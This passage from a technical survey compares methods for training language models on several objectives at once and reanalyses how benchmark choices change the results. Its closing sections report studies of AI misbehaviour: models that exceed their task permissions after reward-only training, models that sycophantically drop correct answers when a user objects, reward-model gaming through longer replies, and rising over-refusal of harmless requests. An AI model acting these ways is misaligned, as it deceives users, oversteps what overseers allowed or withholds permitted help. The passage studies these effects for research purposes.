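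When the checker wrongly fails a response, the model learns to avoid that response, however good it is. When the checker misses a violation, a well-written response that breaks the rules can get the highest advantage in its group. Errors in the writing score mostly affect the order of the passing responses, but if the writing model overrates one failing response, the penalty grows for every failing response.

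Liao and colleagues compared RLMR with three baselines, which used the writing score alone, the constraint check alone, and the average of the two on a common scale. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. An AI judge scores WritingBench, and WriteEval gives the percentage of wins against expert-selected reference answers. The last two columns show how well the model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
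|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.9 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Equal weights | 7.13 | 6.4 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

Training on either reward alone improved one side at the expense of the other, while RLMR improved both. RLMR also beat equal weighting in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models. Some of this lead may come from discarding uninformative groups rather than from the penalty. Without the discarding, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, much closer to equal weighting, although it still scored 77.8 on ComplexBench and 87.1 on IFEval.

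Human judges gave weaker support. In 200 comparisons, they preferred RLMR to equal weighting 33.5% of the time and to the writing score alone 45.5% of the time. The rest were ties or losses. The win rate in the abstract is 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

### MAHALO: separate outputs for separate goals

G3PO and RLMR fix the priorities during training. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes MAHALO, a method that lets the user adjust them afterwards. A language model normally ends in one output layer, or head, which turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. MAHALO gives the model one head per goal, all on the same network.

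Each head learns by DPO from its own preference pairs. For maths accuracy, the team sampled up to 30 solutions per problem and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. For engagement, an AI judge picked out clear, instructive solutions and terse, mechanical ones. The checker's verdicts and the judge's opinions both become preference pairs, so their scores don't need to be on a common scale.

When the model writes, it adds the heads' token scores $z_i$ using weights $w_i$ that the user can change:

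$$\pi(y_t) = \text{Softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)$$

Suppose the accuracy head scores two possible tokens 3 and 1, and the engagement head scores them 0 and 4. With equal weights, the first token has a probability of 27%. If accuracy gets three quarters of the weight, that rises to 62%. The combined score is still a weighted sum, so it doesn't guarantee that the more accurate token will be more likely, but changing these weights requires no new training.

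The table gives percentages for maths and for a Python tutor that talks with a student. "One head" means ordinary DPO on all the pairs together.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths engagement | Tutoring accuracy | Tutoring engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1 | 50.1 | 65.6 | 32.2 |
| One head | 72.5 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 44.6 |
| Accuracy head | 73.5 | 86.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 |
| Engagement head | 72.7 | 88.4 | 69.5 | 44.8 |
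| Both, equal weights | 72.5 | 87.3 | 68.9 | 45.1 |

The largest gain was in how engaging the maths solutions were, and accuracy did not fall. The gain was smaller in human ratings than in the AI judge's. On 100 problems, a majority of three annotators rated 64% of the original solutions and 87% of the new ones as engaging, compared with 46% and 85% for the judge. In tutoring, separate heads did no better than a single head.

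The weights gave the user little control on maths. Across five settings, accuracy varied by 1.6 points and engagement by 2.0, close to the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy head also scored 86.7 on engagement, although the head itself was not trained on engagement pairs. Most of the learning therefore seems to have taken place in the shared network, where the two goals can still interfere.

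For human values, the team trained heads for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With equal weights, reward-model scores rose from 58.0 to 63.9 for helpfulness, from 30.4 to 36.9 for honesty and from 18.9 to 24.8 for truthfulness. Reinforcement learning on an equally weighted sum of the three scores raised helpfulness further, to 67.6, but lowered honesty to 29.2 and truthfulness to 14.6.

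Shen and colleagues also trained one Qwen model with five heads, one for each of the two maths goals and the three values. All five scores rose, but only maths engagement improved by more than two points. The test had no one-head baseline, so it shows that the goals can share a model but not that they need separate heads.

MAHALO has no groups at training time, but the same gaps appear when the team builds the pairs. If the sampled solutions to a problem are all wrong or all right, the problem provides no accuracy pair. It can still provide an engagement pair, and because the judge assesses teaching quality for those pairs, a lively wrong solution could beat a dull right one. A faulty checker or judge reverses some pairs, which introduces errors into that goal's head directly and into the other heads through the shared network. Shen and colleagues tested unreliable scores only while the model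 was writing.

### When the checkable part is minor

Strict priority for correctness makes sense for a drug dose or a maths answer, because good writing doesn't make a wrong answer useful. It is harder to defend when a user asks for a 500-word story and the best draft has 505 words. G3PO would rank that draft below every dull story that kept to the limit. RLMR would lower the probability of that draft, as it would for a 1,000-word story.

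Liao and colleagues argue that in creative writing, meeting only some of the constraints counts as complete failure. This is true when a form cuts off text at a length limit, or when a letter must open with an exact sentence, which is one of their examples. But if the request is casual, most people would probably forgive five extra words.

RLMR's gains on WritingBench suggest that a strict penalty need not make the writing worse. But all its runs with a constraint signal used a pass-or-fail check, so they don't show whether a smaller penalty for a minor breach would work better. G3PO's three training tasks don't help answer this, since each has a definite answer. Its most relevant test used 2,242 open-ended medical questions, where an AI judge checked answers against expert criteria. G3PO scored 48.1% and GRPO 45.4%, but both models had trained on multiple-choice questions, so the test measures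 transfer rather than how G3PO works as a reward for open-ended tasks.

Strict checks also become less informative as constraints accumulate. If a model meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, a response meets all of five constraints 33% of the time and all of ten constraints 11% of the time. With ten constraints, about 40% of groups of eight responses would contain no passing response. RLMR would discard those groups, and G3PO would train on them using the preference score alone.

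Developers could relax the priority without giving it up. Liu and colleagues' formula for conditional rewards counts one score only when another reaches a threshold, so preference could start to count once a response meets, say, eight of ten constraints. For a story, a developer could reverse the roles and count the constraints only if the writing is good enough. To choose between these rules, the developer could ask people to compare strong responses that slightly breach the constraints with weaker ones that comply. If people usually pick the strong responses, strict priority would train the model against their preferences.

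## How the choice of benchmarks and averages changes the verdict

Cai and colleagues report that modular gradient surgery, which removes the conflicting parts of the maths and chat updates, raised Qwen's average across eleven benchmarks by 4.5 points over plain mixing. Each benchmark contributes one eleventh of its own change to that gain, and the table lists these contributions.

| Benchmark | Plain mixing | Modular surgery | Points added to the total |
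|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 26.2 | 59.3 | +3.0 |
| Instruction following, average of two | 22.1 | 28.2 | +1.1 |
| Creative writing | 40.7 | 44.2 | +0.3 |
| Maths, average of three | 58.9 | 60.0 | +0.3 |
| WildBench | 47.1 | 48.3 | +0.1 |
| Knowledge and logic, average of three | 36.5 | 35.3 | −0.3 |

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Without it, the average rises by only 1.7 points, from 41.8 to 43.5, and nearly three quarters of that rise comes from instruction following, which neither run trained on.

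Dropping a benchmark after seeing the scores is a kind of cherry-picking, so a fair check also drops each of the others in turn. Leaving out any one of the other five maths and chat benchmarks gives a gain of between 4.6 and 5.1 points. Only dropping AlpacaEval 2 makes a large difference. Averaging only the scores for maths and chat, the two skills that both runs trained, raises the gain to 6.9 points.

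The ranking of the methods changes as well.

| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | All eleven benchmarks | Without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Modular surgery | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| Global surgery | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| Chat only | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| Chat, then maths | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| Mixing with advantages normalised by task | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| Plain mixing | 40.4 | 41.8 |
| Maths, then chat | 39.7 | 40.2 |

Modular surgery ranks first either way, but plain mixing moves from sixth to third and no longer looks like a weak baseline. The plain mixture's lower chat average compared with the chat-only model also depends on this one benchmark. On WildBench and creative writing alone, the mixture scored slightly higher, 43.9 to 43.2.

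The AlpacaEval 2 score may reflect a real fault in the plain mixture's replies that the other two chat tests missed. People could check this by comparing the replies. Until then, the safest reading is that surgery greatly improved one chat score and did little for the others.

### A scale that goes below zero

WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, while the other ten benchmarks run from 0 to 100. WildBench can move an equally weighted average twice as far as any other benchmark.

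This matters most for Llama, where plain mixing averaged 25.9 and chat followed by maths averaged 21.5. Their WildBench scores, 15.0 and −35.0, account for the whole gap. Without WildBench, chat followed by maths leads slightly, by 27.2 to 27.0. A milder correction is to keep WildBench but put it on the same scale as the other benchmarks, by adding 100 to each score and halving the result. Plain mixing then leads by 2.1 points instead of 4.4.

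Relative gains have a similar problem. Cai and colleagues report a 16.6% gain from modular surgery on Llama, but after the same conversion it would be 13.0%. A percentage gain is meaningful only if a score of zero means no skill, which isn't the case on WildBench.

The choice of reference replies can change the sign of a model's score. The best model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained scored 50.4 against GPT-4's replies but −15.8 against replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It led the counterpart that replied without planning by 8.4 points with GPT-4 as the reference and by 11.7 with Gemini, so the gap between the two models changed much less than their scores did.

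### Small contests and lucky checkpoints

Qwen's maths average rose by 1.1 points under modular surgery. GSM8K rose by 0.8 and MATH-500 fell by 0.9, so the gain comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The models attempted each problem four times, and correct answers rose from 13 to 17 out of 120. If we treat the attempts as independent, the standard error of this 3.3-point difference is about four percentage points, which is larger than the difference.

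NVIDIA averaged 64 attempts per problem when it tested Nemotron-Cascade on AIME. Averaging makes one model's score on those 30 problems much steadier, but it doesn't show how the model would do on 30 different problems, or how much the score would change after training with another random seed.

Wang and colleagues noted that scores also fluctuate between checkpoints. The unified Nemotron-Cascade model's IFBench score fell by 2.3 points during code training and rose by 2.7 during software engineering training, although neither stage was meant to teach instruction following. Depending on which stage they measured, a researcher could have reported interference from the code training or transfer from the software engineering training.

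As with Olmo 3's nine mixtures, picking the best of many checkpoints exaggerates a method's advantage, especially if its developers test the baseline only once. It is fairer to choose every method's checkpoints by the same rule on a separate set of problems, then run the final benchmarks.

### What AI judges reward

An AI judge may rate a reply higher because it is longer or has more headings and lists. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if the two replies were equally long. WildBench instead gives the judge a hand-checked list of criteria for each prompt.

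The same training run can look successful on one benchmark and harmful on another. When Bhaskar and colleagues used a weaker reward model, Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 29.7 to 43.3, but its WildBench score fell from −1.6 to −5.9 and its creative-writing score fell from 75.1 to 63.3. Its score on the second version of Arena-Hard barely changed.

Arena-Hard has an optional correction called style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula to separate their effect from the rest of the judge's preference. Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. If longer replies account for 0.60 of that gap, the remaining 0.25 corresponds to a win rate of 56%. Extra length sometimes contains useful information, and in those cases the correction also removes some real quality.

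Wang and colleagues used style control to compare reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training with smaller reward models produced Arena-Hard gains that shrank more under style control, and the drop was substantial for the smallest. Training with the smallest model raised the reward largely by making replies longer, while reply lengths stayed much more stable with the largest.

The problem would have been hard to foresee from a benchmark of the reward models themselves. On RewardBench, the smallest reward model scored 92.0 and the largest 95.2. Wang and colleagues found that scores this high no longer predict which reward model will produce the best chat model.

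In a mixed run, this bias could make the chat training look more successful than it was. If chat scores rise mainly because replies get longer, a developer may give chat a larger share of the prompts for little real benefit.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the benchmark has the same name. For creative writing, Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and Cai and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.

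### Tests that resemble the training reward

Training and evaluation also overlap on checkable constraints, much as DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward overlaps with Arena-Hard. In their three-task runs, Cai and colleagues calculated the instruction-following reward with IFEval's scoring code. Much of NVIDIA's instruction data also applied IFEval's types of constraint to other prompts.

IFBench was designed to test constraints that a model has not practised. The finished 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade thinking model met 83.7% of IFEval's requirements but scored only 41.4 on IFBench. It would be easy to conclude that the model had merely memorised IFEval's constraint types. But IFBench is also harder, so the scores alone can't tell us that. The changes since fine-tuning are more informative:

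| Nemotron-Cascade model | IFEval gain | IFBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8B thinking | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 8B unified | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| 14B thinking | 12.1 | 17.4 |

All three models improved at least as much on the unfamiliar constraints as on the familiar ones. Much of what they learned therefore carried over. NVIDIA had also trained on a second family of constraints that IFBench's developers created for training, which probably helped.

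The starting point also affects the comparison. When gains are measured from the end of RLHF instead, the 8-billion-parameter thinking model improves twice as much on IFEval as on IFBench, largely because instruction training first had to reverse the IFEval drop. A team that ran only IFBench would have missed that interference.

### Comparing models on more equal terms

A single-domain expert is a good baseline for a mixed model. Researchers can match its training to the mixed run by using either the same number of prompts from the expert's domain or the same total number of steps. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the experts trained for two passes match the mixed run on in-domain prompts, and those trained for four passes roughly match it on total steps.

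| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths | Chat | Chat without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only, two passes | 61.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Maths only, four passes | 60.3 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Chat only, two passes | 54.8 | 47.9 | 43.2 |
| Chat only, four passes | 58.7 | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 43.9 |
| Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 46.3 |
| Chat (four), then maths (two) | 61.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

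Modular surgery beat the two-pass chat expert by 2.7 points but matched the four-pass one, so more chat training could explain the lead just as well as transfer from maths to chat. The result at equal steps is still good for surgery, because it produced a model within 0.3 points of both the maths and chat experts in about the time it takes to train one of them.

Plotting maths scores against chat scores shows more than a total does. One model is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. By that test, modular surgery beats plain mixing on Qwen, but it doesn't beat training for four passes on chat and then two on maths. The sequentially trained model scored 1.6 points higher on maths and 3.4 lower on chat. Without AlpacaEval 2, the two models are level on chat and the sequential one still leads on maths, although it trained on nearly 50% more prompts.

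On Llama, global and modular surgery have nearly equal totals, but here too one is better at maths and the other at chat, so the right method depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

Developers can plot every saved checkpoint instead of only the last. If one method's whole path lies above and to the right of another's, its advantage is unlikely to come from a lucky checkpoint. Repeating each run with a few random seeds would show how much the paths vary between runs. More attempts at the same test questions can't replace those repeats, because they all come from the same trained model.

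For open-ended tasks, the final judge should be a model that was not used to compute the reward and is given different instructions, and people should check a sample of its judgments. With 200 human comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 3.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish two mixtures with similar win rates, but precise enough to easily confirm or refute a change as large as the 33-point jump on AlpacaEval 2.

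### Harmful requests, needless refusals and flattery

Cai and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared their trained models on benchmarks that don't test for harmful compliance, over-refusal or flattery. NVIDIA chose its RLHF prompts partly to make the model harmless, but its stage-by-stage results don't show whether RLHF did so, or whether 500 steps of maths training undid the effect. RewardBench's safety category tests the reward model rather than the trained language model.

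The best available measurements come from training on checkable tasks alone. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained with RLVR on maths or code, and two fine-tuned on worked solutions, with their starting models. The comparison used 1,418 harmful prompts in five sets, and a classifier labelled each reply as harmful or not. On average, the rate of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 after supervised fine-tuning.

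The models' results are split after RLVR, which the average does not show. The next table shows the percentage of harmful replies on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Before | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 28.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6 | 52.6 and 38.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 17.1 (maths), 14.9 (code) | – |
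| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 and 50.3 |

The rate of harmful replies fell only in the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful replies to most of the prompts before training. It rose in the other four, by 2.8 points on average. Three of those increases are small enough to be noise, but the largest model's 5.8-point rise is less likely to be. On the four smaller sets, that model's rate changed by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. RLVR was clearly much safer than supervised fine-tuning from the same 32-billion-parameter model, but it's less clear that it left safety unchanged.

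Cho and colleagues also prove that RLVR preserves safety if the kinds of response that earn reward are no more or less safe than the rest. That condition is plausible for school maths but fails when breaking a rule helps to complete the task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has limited permissions. The starting model completed 72.9% of attempts without exceeding its permissions. This share fell to 25.0% after training on the task reward alone, but was 91.7% when the reward also penalised violations, which a program could detect.

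A model should refuse every prompt in the five harmful sets, so one that refused everything would get a perfect score. Testing for over-refusal requires harmless requests as well. Reflection AI measured both for Beam, which combines separately trained experts through distillation. During reinforcement learning, the safety expert's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Distillation therefore reversed about half of the safety gain and most of the loss in compliance. The average of the two measures would have changed little at either step.

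Sycophancy needs its own test, because a model can know the right answer and still give it up when a user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model they could compare with its base gave up correct answers more often than the base did, even when both had been equally sure of them.

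The effect of each training stage varied between models. In Tülu 3, the supervised model gave in most readily, and DPO reduced this tendency. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, the tendency grew through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of each recipe was responsible. Comparing a mixed run with matched single-domain runs could help identify it.

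They also warn against measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. Post-training makes models more confident, so a wrong suggestion in the question itself changes fewer answers, even when it shifts the model's probabilities just as much. A maths-heavy mixture that lowers entropy could look less sycophantic for the same reason. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the mixed model and the experts on questions where the models were equally confident.
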